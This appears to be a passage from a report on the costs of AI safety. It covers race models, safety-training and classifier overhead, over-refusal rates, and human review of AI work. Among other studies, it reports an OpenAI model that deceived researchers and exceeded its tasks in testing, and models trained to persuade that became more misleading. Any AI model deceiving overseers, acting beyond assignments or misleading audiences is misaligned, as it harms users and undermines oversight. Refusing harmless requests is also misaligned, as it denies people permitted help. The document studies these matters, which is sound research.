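If precautions set a team back half as much, the five-team figures fall to 0, 2 and 27 percent. Even if they set a team back by only 1 percent of the range, five fully informed teams still have a 2.5 percent chance of disaster, because the two best teams may happen to be almost equally capable. Extra teams usually add danger, except when precautions set teams back only slightly and teams know only their own capability, since a weak team that takes risks is then unlikely to beat many others.

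The result about information depends on the details of the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which revealing capabilities reduces the risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners nearly guarantees victory.

In all three of Armstrong and colleagues' cases, the teams accept a risk of disaster, but the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had taken full precautions.

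### When unsafe developers spread

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who race in pairs for a prize and tend to imitate whoever does better. An unsafe developer works $v$ times as fast as a safe one, but with probability $p$ it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. Developers that finish together split the prize.

Suppose the race is short and the prize is much larger than any income along the way. Two safe teams can then expect half the prize each. Two unsafe teams also get half each, but they get it $v$ times sooner and keep it with probability $1-p$. Han and colleagues count gains per unit of time, so all the developers are better off safe when

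$$p > 1-\frac{1}{v}.$$

Whether safe development spreads is a separate matter. A safe team wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. If both kinds of rival are equally common, safe teams do better only when $\tfrac12 > \tfrac32\,v(1-p)$, or

$$p > 1-\frac{1}{3v}.$$

Between these two thresholds, unsafe teams spread even though every team would prefer everyone to be safe. If skipping safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, this happens when the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent. At 60 percent, for example, two safe teams racing each other expect 0.5 of a prize each, and two unsafe teams expect 0.3 each. But an unsafe team racing a safe one expects 0.6, so a safe team has a reason to start skipping safety.

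With $N$ teams in each race, the upper threshold becomes $1-1/(N H_N v)$, where $H_N = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$, and the lower one stays the same.

| Speed of unsafe teams ($v$) | All better off safe above | Safety spreads above (two teams) | Safety spreads above (five teams) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 1% | 67% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% | 94% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 97% |

The upper threshold barely depends on how much time safety takes. Even when skipping it makes a team only 1 percent faster, unsafe development spreads among pairs of teams unless the chance of disaster exceeds two thirds. This result follows from assuming that the teams start level and that the faster one always wins. Under those assumptions, it seems to support the selection argument at almost any penalty.

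Relaxing those assumptions makes a large difference. In a contest with a decisiveness of 1, safe teams would win 40 percent of their races against rivals 1.5 times as fast, and unsafe development would spread only if the chance of disaster were below 45 percent, instead of 78 percent. The original model also assumes that a safe team gets nothing when a disaster ruins the unsafe winner. If it received the prize instead, the threshold would be 54 percent. A safe team will also beat a rival 1.5 times as fast if it has done more than a third of the work when the rival starts. So a tiny penalty is enough only in a race that is very close and completely decisive.

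The calculation also includes payoffs only for the developers, not for the public. Han and colleagues find the same thresholds for short races when a disaster also harms the rival team. Below the lower threshold, unsafe development is better for the developers but could still be terrible for everyone else.

In a long race, income along the way matters more than the prize. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, precautions cost a safe team half of what it earns in each round against another safe team. If nobody detects unsafe work, teams that are always safe prevail only when the chance of disaster is above 64 percent. If unsafe teams have a 50 percent chance of being caught in each round and losing that round's income, safe teams prevail whatever the chance of disaster. Safe teams can therefore prevail in a long race despite a penalty of half their income, even though a 1 percent loss of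 speed can make them lose a short one. A later version, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), keeps the choice between safe and unsafe work but considers competitors that differ from one another.

### Losing and expecting to lose

Careful development can disappear through selection, when unsafe developers win and careful ones lose their influence, or through choice, when careful developers drop their precautions because they expect to lose. Selection requires a real penalty, which in a race means a delay longer than the lead, but choice only requires developers to fear such a penalty. The danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model comes entirely from choice, since the same team wins either way. A leader that believes its lead is half its true size will take half the precautions it could take without losing.

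*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) shows how much a mistaken fear can matter in a race between three laboratories for a commercial prize. Each laboratory's chance of winning depends on the differences between their arrival dates, as in Hirshleifer's version of the contest success function. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by 2.5. A laboratory that is a year ahead of both rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

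Suppose one of three evenly matched laboratories in a race cares only about winning without a disaster, and precautions would remove its own risk of causing one. If the precautions take one month, its chance of winning falls from 33.3 percent to 31.7 percent, so it should skip them only if its risk of causing a disaster without them is below 5 percent. If it wrongly believes these one-month precautions will take six months, it expects its chance of winning to fall to 24 percent and will skip them at any risk up to 27 percent.

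Gan also compares what the laboratories would choose separately with what they would choose together. When they choose separately, they race through the last stage of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. If the rule can add at most 12 months, the chance is 47 percent. The laboratories stay level in all these cases, so none of them gains an advantage from the extra speed. The figures are illustrative, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario and set the value of a head start so that the laboratories would choose to race that fast.

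*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played an online version of such a race in pairs. In each round, a safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by 1.5, and unsafe moves also had a higher immediate payoff. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but each unsafe move increased the winner's chance of losing everything. For a player who made only unsafe moves, that risk reached its maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

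Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either, but their rivals' behavior did. When two players were level, one who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of playing unsafe next if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though the evidence was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included.

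These patterns fit an explanation based on choice, because the careful players were still in the game when they changed their behavior. But Fernández Domingos and Han found the patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they caution against interpreting them as causal. A company's board also has more time, more information and much more to lose than someone playing a short online game.

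*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states which see coming second as an infinite loss will dismantle their safeguards however large the potential catastrophe. This follows if they really see it that way, but a leader who expects to die in the catastrophe has little reason to regard second place as infinitely worse. An unfounded fear of falling behind is also easier to remedy than a real penalty, because a developer that learns its precautions take one month instead of six can keep them without giving up anything it values. Accurate information won't remove the penalty if a rival really is about to overtake the developer.

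### What cheaper computing does

Jensen and colleagues let teams buy their way out of part of the conflict. Each team buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Write $X_p$ and $X_s$ for the computing it devotes to performance and safety. Its performance $P$ and its odds $S$ of avoiding a disaster are

$$P = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad S = A X_s^{\alpha} P^{-\theta}.$$

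The constants $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the team is, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. The key number, $\theta$, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. A team that doubles its spending on both safety and performance multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$.

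Jensen and colleagues find that when the teams are identical, a higher price for computing makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both one half, so that the threshold is 1. If $\theta$ is 1.5, a team that doubles all its computing reduces its odds of avoiding a disaster from 10 to 1 to about 8.4 to 1. Cheaper computing then increases the risk, because the extra performance adds more danger than the extra safety work removes. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the same doubling improves the odds to about 11.9 to 1, so making computing more expensive would increase the risk. A general tax on AI chips could therefore raise or lower the risk, and no one can tell which without measuring $\theta$.

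A large enough subsidy for one team leaves the others barely able to compete, so the favored team can spend heavily on safety without fear of losing. But a small subsidy can raise the risk of disaster. If it goes to a team that is moderately more worried about disaster than its rival, the rival may spend less on safety to keep up, and the careful team's extra safety may not make up for this. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general. The results depend on the prize being fixed, because a team that also profits from better performance would spend part of a large subsidy on improving performance.

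### How much delay a lead can cover

By late 2026, the best American developers led by a few months at most. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared proprietary models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

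The frontier's lead over open-weight models depends on the capability. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general capability in the spring, but its *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts that gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

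A lead of 93 days leaves little time for a safety delay that has to fit within it. Leike estimated, in the years after GPT-3, that aligning a new model takes about three months, which would use up nearly all of the lead. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days between generations. A 90-day wait would also use up nearly all of the lead, at least against developers the rule didn't bind. A developer that spent 30 extra days on each generation would lose nearly all of its lead after three generations if its rivals spent none.

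Proprietary developers have even less time to spare when competing with each other. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis as of October 23. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. By that measure, OpenAI's flagship model had no lead over Google's to give up for safety.

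These gaps are imperfect measures of a lead in a race. Raschka counts only public models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and another 29 days behind a month later because it hadn't improved. A rival may also need more or less time to catch up than the number of days it was behind.

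A leader's delay may also slow its followers. American companies accuse Chinese developers of training their models on the output of American ones. If that explains much of the Chinese developers' progress, withholding a new American model also deprives them of training material. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, owed its gains to such copying, and 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that the accusation is less plausible because K3.1 Pro improved despite new American defenses.

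### OpenAI's delay in autumn 2026

OpenAI accepted a delay of this kind when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The company confirmed the decision on September 28, 2026, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had been due in October and was meant to be much better at working without human help. In testing, it had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

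OpenAI's customers therefore waited between a few days and two months longer for a new flagship. In Gan's illustrative contest, a two-month delay would lower a laboratory's chance of beating two equal rivals from 33 to 30 percent. When OpenAI accepted this delay, Anthropic already had models that scored at least as well as OpenAI's, and Google and Moonshot released theirs in October, during the wait. This is evidence against the strongest claim about choice, that no developer in a close race will give up time for safety.

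But the case is weak evidence of how large a penalty a developer would accept. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would also have bothered paying customers, since few companies want software that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. A developer that cared only about profit might have shelved the model too. The case would be a clearer test if OpenAI had withheld a model that customers liked and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

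Nobody outside the company can say how GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored or sold, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra would have arrived in November anyway. OpenAI had other new models on sale, including GPT-6.1 Sol, so it lost only part of its business during the wait. A laboratory can also keep using an unreleased model for its own research, losing sales but little or no time in the race to build the next one.

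## What aligning a model has been found to cost

OpenAI found an alignment tax when it trained the first InstructGPT models, versions of GPT-3 that learned from human feedback to follow instructions. The new models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training text into the feedback training recovered most but not all of the loss, according to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes a later study by Lin and colleagues, which found losses in the same two skills and in reading comprehension. Of the remedies they tried, merging the models from before and after the training worked best. But in tests by Anthropic, DeepMind and Google, alignment training sometimes raised scores, and Anthropic's larger models did as well or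 better after it.

Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. If the same work were enough for a model ten times as expensive, it would add only 0.5 to 2 percent to that model's development cost, though he expects developers to spend more on aligning their larger models.

### Safety training and reasoning

Larger losses appeared in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters to imitate 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. In one version of the experiment, each refusal followed the same short thought, that the model should not answer, and in the other it followed long reasoning about the request.

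Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of a set of harmful prompts and averaged 63.4 percent on three tests of mathematics and science. Training on the reasoned refusals reduced harmful answers to 30.8 percent and the test average to 56.3 percent. Training on the bare refusals reduced harmful answers to 0.8 percent, but the test average fell to 32.5 percent, below the 40.8 percent of the ordinary language model from which the reasoning model was built. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the model solved 4, down from 12. The training took about ten minutes on eight processors, so development took few resources and nearly all of the tax was lost performance.

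Huang and colleagues suspected that safety examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having a smaller model rephrase the examples in its own words before it was trained on them. For the bare refusals, rephrasing removed about three quarters of the damage, while the average safety score fell only from 99.5 to 96.3 percent.

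Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of imitating someone else's answers. They trained on harmful requests together with problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. At each step, the method calculates one adjustment to the model that would improve safety, $g_s$, and another that would improve reasoning, $g_r$. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning:

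$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r .$$

The table compares average reasoning scores before and after safety training. The three research groups used different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Safety training | Before | After |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Bare refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
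| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Reasoned refusals | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Bare refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Bare refusals, rephrased by the model | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | Reinforcement learning | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion | Reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 73.8 |

Sun and colleagues say their method effectively eliminates the tax, which overstates the result a little. Their 7-billion-parameter model gained slightly on three of the five tests but lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test that would matter more than the average to a company selling a coding assistant. The comparison also favors the method, because the safety-trained models had extra practice in mathematics and coding that the originals lacked. A careless rival could give its model the same practice without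 the safety training, and perhaps score higher than both the original and the safety-trained models.

Still, most of the large losses seem to come from crude training methods. The same method can also cause very different losses in different models. After training on a safety dataset called STAR-1, Xie and colleagues' model lost 17 points, while the 7-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues used lost only 4.

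### Refusals and thinner answers

Safety training may also make a model refuse harmless requests, which reasoning tests don't measure. Sun and colleagues tested this with prompts that look dangerous but aren't. Safety training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on these prompts from 4.7 percent to 47.7 percent, and further training on harmless examples lowered it to 22.3 percent. If such prompts make up 1 percent of customers' requests, the remaining increase over the original model affects fewer than one request in 500.

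Some customers have a much larger share of their harmless requests refused. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a biosecurity screening test in which Claude Opus 4.8 declined to assess 6.6 percent of harmless biological sequences and Claude Sonnet 5 declined 37.6 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined almost none of the harmless sequences, but it also declined none of the toxins.

Safety training can also make a model's answers worse when it doesn't refuse. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open-weight models with copies whose weights had been altered to suppress refusals. Another AI system judged which gave the more helpful answers to sensitive but harmless questions. On two of the three sets of questions, the original models refused only slightly more often than the altered ones, but their answers were still less helpful, mainly because they were less practical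 and less comprehensive. This loss of helpfulness was usually larger in the five other languages tested than in English, and speakers of many of those languages also got weaker protection from harmful answers.

Developers also run separate filters to detect dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the overhead of two generations of these filters. The first increased compute by 23.7 percent and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The second increases compute by about 1 percent and refuses 0.05 percent of harmless queries. It uses less compute because a simple probe, which reuses calculations the model has already made, screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute.

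In the earlier example, two suppliers compete in a price-sensitive market with a decisiveness of 12, and computing makes up half the price. The first filters would have cut the share of a supplier that used them from 50 to 21 percent. The second filters would cut it from 50 to 48.5 percent.

Safeguards that make a model slightly less useful on average can make it much less useful to a few customers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the filters cautiously, so they passed some queries on risky subjects to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in under 5 percent of sessions on average. If the weaker model's answers were worth a fifth less, the average loss in value would be under 1 percent, but people who work in biology or computer security would have borne most of it. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that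 the founder of a company that routes queries between models told reporters his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic had by then loosened the biology filters, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this cut handovers on biology queries by about 85 percent.

### What a model gains by misleading people

The selection argument depends on how much a rival gains by being less scrupulous. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes close to measuring this. El and Zou had two small models, Llama and Qwen, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. An audience of 20 simulated people chose between two versions of each message, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. In the variant shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's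 comments. El and Zou then compared each model with the same model before this training, and used a separate AI system to check for false or misleading content.

| Model and task | Win rate against untrained self | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
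| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The models became more misleading in five of the six cases, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. Like the simulated audience, human participants tended to prefer the trained Llama model's sales pitch, choosing it in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons.

However, dishonesty explains only part of the gains from training to win. If the trained Llama model had replaced every misleading sales pitch with an honest one that lost, its win rate would have fallen by at most 2.6 percentage points, to 53.3 percent, and it would have kept more than half of its gain. Honesty could reduce the win rate further if the AI that checked the pitches missed milder exaggerations. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as made from "high-quality materials",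 which El and Zou consider potentially misleading though not strictly false. A more direct way to measure the effect of honesty would be to train a second model on the same feedback, without the misleading winners, and compare the two models' win rates.

The Llama model's social media posts became more popular and *less* misleading, so the price isn't always positive.

### Can the tax be negative?

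Some alignment researchers argue that the alignment tax is often negative, because an AI system that ignores what people want isn't much use to them. InstructGPT is their best example. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A company that wanted only to make money would have trained InstructGPT anyway. If other techniques improve both safety and usefulness, competition will spread them instead of eliminating them.

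Critics object that this argument confuses helpfulness with safety. Human feedback can teach a model both to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones, but a company could ask its raters to reward only helpfulness. Suppose a raw language model earns $10 per customer, one trained only to be helpful earns $100, and one trained to be both helpful and harmless earns $97. Alignment training as a whole has then added $87, but the selection argument is about the 3 percent advantage a competitor gets by skipping the harmlessness training.

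By this standard InstructGPT doesn't show a negative tax. Yoon and colleagues' altered models are a better baseline than raw GPT-3, because they are still helpful but seldom refuse. The tax could still be negative where customers want the safer behavior, as they probably do when they give an AI system access to their accounts. Even then, safety has a cost if the developer could improve the product more by spending the same money another way.

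Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a mathematical definition that covers both cases. It treats a model's internal state as a point in a space of $d$ dimensions and assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in that space, $v$, and each capability to another. Alignment training can move the state by at most a distance $B$. The tax rate is

$$\tau = \lVert P_C\, v\rVert^2,$$

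where $P_C v$ is the part of the safety direction that lies within the space of capability directions. At a rate of 0, training can improve safety without affecting any capability. Otherwise, the most safety it can add while holding every capability fixed is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$.

With a single capability, the rate is the squared cosine of the angle between the safety and capability directions. At 120 degrees it is 0.25, and a developer that gives up no capability can still get 87 percent of the maximum safety gain. Getting the full gain reduces capability by $B/2$. At 60 degrees the rate is also 0.25, but the maximum safety gain increases capability by $B/2$. The rate therefore measures how entangled safety and capability are, while the sign of the cosine determines whether the maximum safety gain lowers or raises capability. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any safety gain requires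 a capability loss, but this is true only if the directions are opposed.

Young also splits the rate into two parts. The first comes from unrelated directions that overlap because the model has a limited number of dimensions. It averages 2.5 percent with 100 unrelated capabilities and 4,000 dimensions, and it shrinks as models grow, provided the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. The second comes from real connections between safety and particular tasks, and a larger model doesn't reduce it. A developer could in principle estimate the rate for each task before any safety training.

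Young suggests that aligning a model harms its reasoning more than its other abilities because reasoning shares internal mechanisms with safety, though no new measurements support this theory yet. It may be part of the explanation, but in one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, rewording the training examples removed most of the loss in reasoning, even though the model still learned to refuse the same requests.

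### Spending heavily on a few actions

A developer could also accept a very high tax on a very small number of actions. If safety precautions multiply the cost of an action by $k$, and the developer applies them to a fraction $f$ of its computing, the total cost rises by

$$f\,(k-1).$$

Precautions that make an action a hundred times as expensive add only 9.9 percent to a developer's total costs if they apply to 0.1 percent of the work, though they would bankrupt the developer if they applied to all of it. For that 9.9 percent, the developer could use slower and more transparent models for the riskiest tasks, or have several systems check every step.

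This argument, which proponents of expensive safety methods made in June 2026, depends on being able to identify the 0.1 percent of actions that are dangerous. If a detector catches every dangerous action but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, the precautions apply to about 1.1 percent of actions and the total cost more than doubles. The increase stays near 20 percent only if the detector flags no more than one harmless action in a thousand. Missing a dangerous action is worse than a false alarm, because that action gets no extra protection.

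The developer could reduce the need for detection by limiting what most of its AI systems can do. Companies already give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and have everyone else send them requests. The developer could likewise prevent ordinary AI systems from moving money or changing a safety-critical database unless they go through an expensive, well-tested system.

The amount of computing that the dangerous actions use also matters. Training a new frontier model is one decision among millions, but it takes an enormous amount of computing. If the riskiest 0.1 percent of actions used 5 percent of a company's computing, precautions that made those actions a hundred times as expensive would make its total computing bill almost six times as large. Such precautions also wouldn't address the process that worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which people lose influence through millions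 of ordinary business decisions, none of them catastrophic.

### Work that people cannot evaluate

Nearly all of these figures concern behavior that a person or another AI system can recognize as good or bad. Refusing to help with a weapon is an easy case. Xie and colleagues found that as few as ten examples were enough to make a reasoning model refuse harmful requests, probably because it could already distinguish them from harmless ones and only had to learn to refuse. Developers can't count on so few examples being enough for tasks like designing a drug or running a company when nobody can tell whether the result is good.

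Checking only final answers can miss problems even in the easy cases. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the original DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, gave safe answers to about 95 percent of harmful prompts, but its reasoning met the safety standard only 38 percent of the time. Their training raised the share of safe reasoning to 73 percent and lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 1.3 points. So aligning a model's reasoning as well as its answers can also involve little loss of capability, at least when a grader can read the reasoning and knows what to look for.

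Leike wants AI systems to help people evaluate a model's work when they struggle to do so themselves. The cost depends partly on when people need that help. If developers need it only during training, they can spread the expense over all their customers, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. If every important answer needs its own investigation, the cost grows with use. Anthropic's 1 percent is a poor guide to that cost, because filtering for known dangers is much easier.

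There may also be tasks for which no alignment method works. A careful developer would then have to keep its AI off those tasks, and its competitive penalty would be everything a less careful rival could earn from them.

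## What human supervision has been found to cost

A firm can keep using an AI system it doesn't fully trust if people check the system's work. How much this costs depends on what the checks prevent. Write $W$ for the cost of the reviewer's time on one check and $D$ for the cost of the delay. Suppose the AI makes a serious error with probability $q$, the reviewer catches it with probability $s$, and catching it saves the firm an amount $L$ after paying for the repair. The net cost of the check is then

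$$C = W + D - q\,s\,L,$$

and the check breaks even at an error rate of

$$q^* = \frac{W+D}{s\,L}.$$

At higher error rates $C$ is negative, and a rival loses money by skipping the check. As in the freight broker example, $L$ includes only losses the firm itself would bear, so it leaves out harm to other people that the firm doesn't have to pay for.

### A check that pays and one that doesn't

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional office work, gives figures for a kind of human review that can easily be worth its cost. Experts took an average of 404 minutes ($361 in wages) to do a task and 109 minutes ($86) to review a model's attempt. In 39 percent of comparisons, they preferred GPT-5's work to a human expert's. Other experts rated about 29 percent of the losing attempts bad or catastrophic, so up to about 18 percent of all GPT-5's work was unusable.

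Suppose a bad document costs a firm $2,000 if it reaches a client and $361 to redo, so catching it saves $1,639. If the wait costs $14 and the reviewer catches 80 percent of bad documents, each check costs $100 and prevents an expected loss of about $236. Human oversight therefore saves the firm a net amount of about $136 per document. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 7.6 percent, less than half of GPT-5's.

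Suppose a programmer has to approve every command a coding agent wants to run. Each approval takes ten seconds, which costs 25 cents at $90 an hour. If one command in 10,000 would do $1,000 of damage, even a perfect reviewer would prevent an expected loss of only 10 cents per approval. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, which would reduce the expected savings to 1.4 cents. At that catch rate, approvals would break even only if 0.18 percent of commands were dangerous, 18 times the assumed rate.

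These examples fix the length of the check, but a reviewer can also choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, assumes that someone who looks for $V$ minutes finds an existing error with probability $1-e^{-V/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find one. If an uncaught error costs $c$ minutes of work later and a caught one takes $R$ minutes to repair, the best checking time is

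$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R},$$

and below the error rate $q^\dagger$ it is best not to check at all. In Lijo's example, errors take 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to clean up if missed, so $q^\dagger$ is about 0.85 percent. When the AI errs 10 percent of the time, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each task, which saves about 42 minutes net. When it errs 1 percent of the time, the best check lasts 50 seconds and saves about four.

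A reviewer who mistakes the first situation for the second will finish 12 minutes sooner but cause an average of about 46 minutes of extra work later. Lijo tested this kind of mistake on an AI reviewer that compared draft briefs with company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and the share of briefs that went out with a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5 percent. People may respond differently. But if they make the same mistake, a firm will notice its rival's speed long before it notices the rival's losses, and might copy an unprofitable practice.

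Firms can't assume that an AI's error rate is below the break-even rate either. To be 95 percent confident that it is below 0.85 percent, someone has to audit 352 pieces of work on the same kind of task and find no errors. At *GDPval*'s $86 per review, the audit would cost about $30,000. A large firm could spread that over many thousands of documents, while a small one might find it cheaper to keep checking.

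Review also limits speed. GPT-5 finished its tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts. Once an expert had reviewed its work and redone whatever fell short, the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast as an expert working alone, or 1.39 times if GPT-5 could keep trying. Even if the model never needed correcting, the time spent on review would keep the process less than four times as fast. A firm that sells unreviewed work is therefore much faster and pays less than a dollar per task for computing, but it can sell only to customers who will accept the errors.

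These ratios probably exaggerate the burden. *GDPval* assumes the AI's work needs a complete redo whenever the expert didn't prefer it to the human version, although the most common rating for the work that lost was "acceptable but subpar". It also leaves out the time firms already spend reviewing human employees' work.

### Whether people improve an AI's decisions

Reviewers can also introduce errors, so the formula needs another term, $(1-q)\,f\,H$, where $f$ is the chance that the reviewer changes a correct result to a wrong one and $H$ is the resulting loss. Measuring $f$ and $s$ separately is difficult, but an experiment can measure their combined effect by comparing an AI working alone with the same AI under a person who makes the final decision.

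Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that compared people, AI, and the two together. They measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

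Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two tasks that show how adding a person to an AI system can affect a firm's costs. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. If every mistake costs $10, involving a person adds 40 cents per decision on top of the person's wages. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time and the two together 90 percent. Here the person saves $1.70 per decision, and is worth including if that covers the wages and the delay. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

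Most of those systems predate modern chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined result would rank at the 36th percentile of results from the better one alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

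The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because the higher of two noisy scores is more likely to have benefited from luck. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects include the AI working alone, and the results vary widely between experiments. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), for example, people who could answer only slightly more than a third of the questions by themselves still improved on the AI systems they worked with. The teams were right 81.7 percent of the time, while the best AI on each team would have been right about three quarters of the time. The people overruled all the AI answers in only 7.7 percent of cases, so they helped mostly by choosing well among those answers.

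These experiments suggest that where AI is already better than people, a firm that has a person make every final decision may well lose quality as well as money. The experiments leave out prices and rivals, so they can't show how many customers the firm would lose. Average scores also reveal little about the rare, very expensive mistakes that are often the reason for having a person there.

Studies that only compare people with and without AI are less useful here, because the careful firm competes with AI working without people. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI, found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks with early-2025 AI tools. Lijo's analysis of METR's data shows that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks, so a firm may not learn which tasks to hand over even from a well-run trial.

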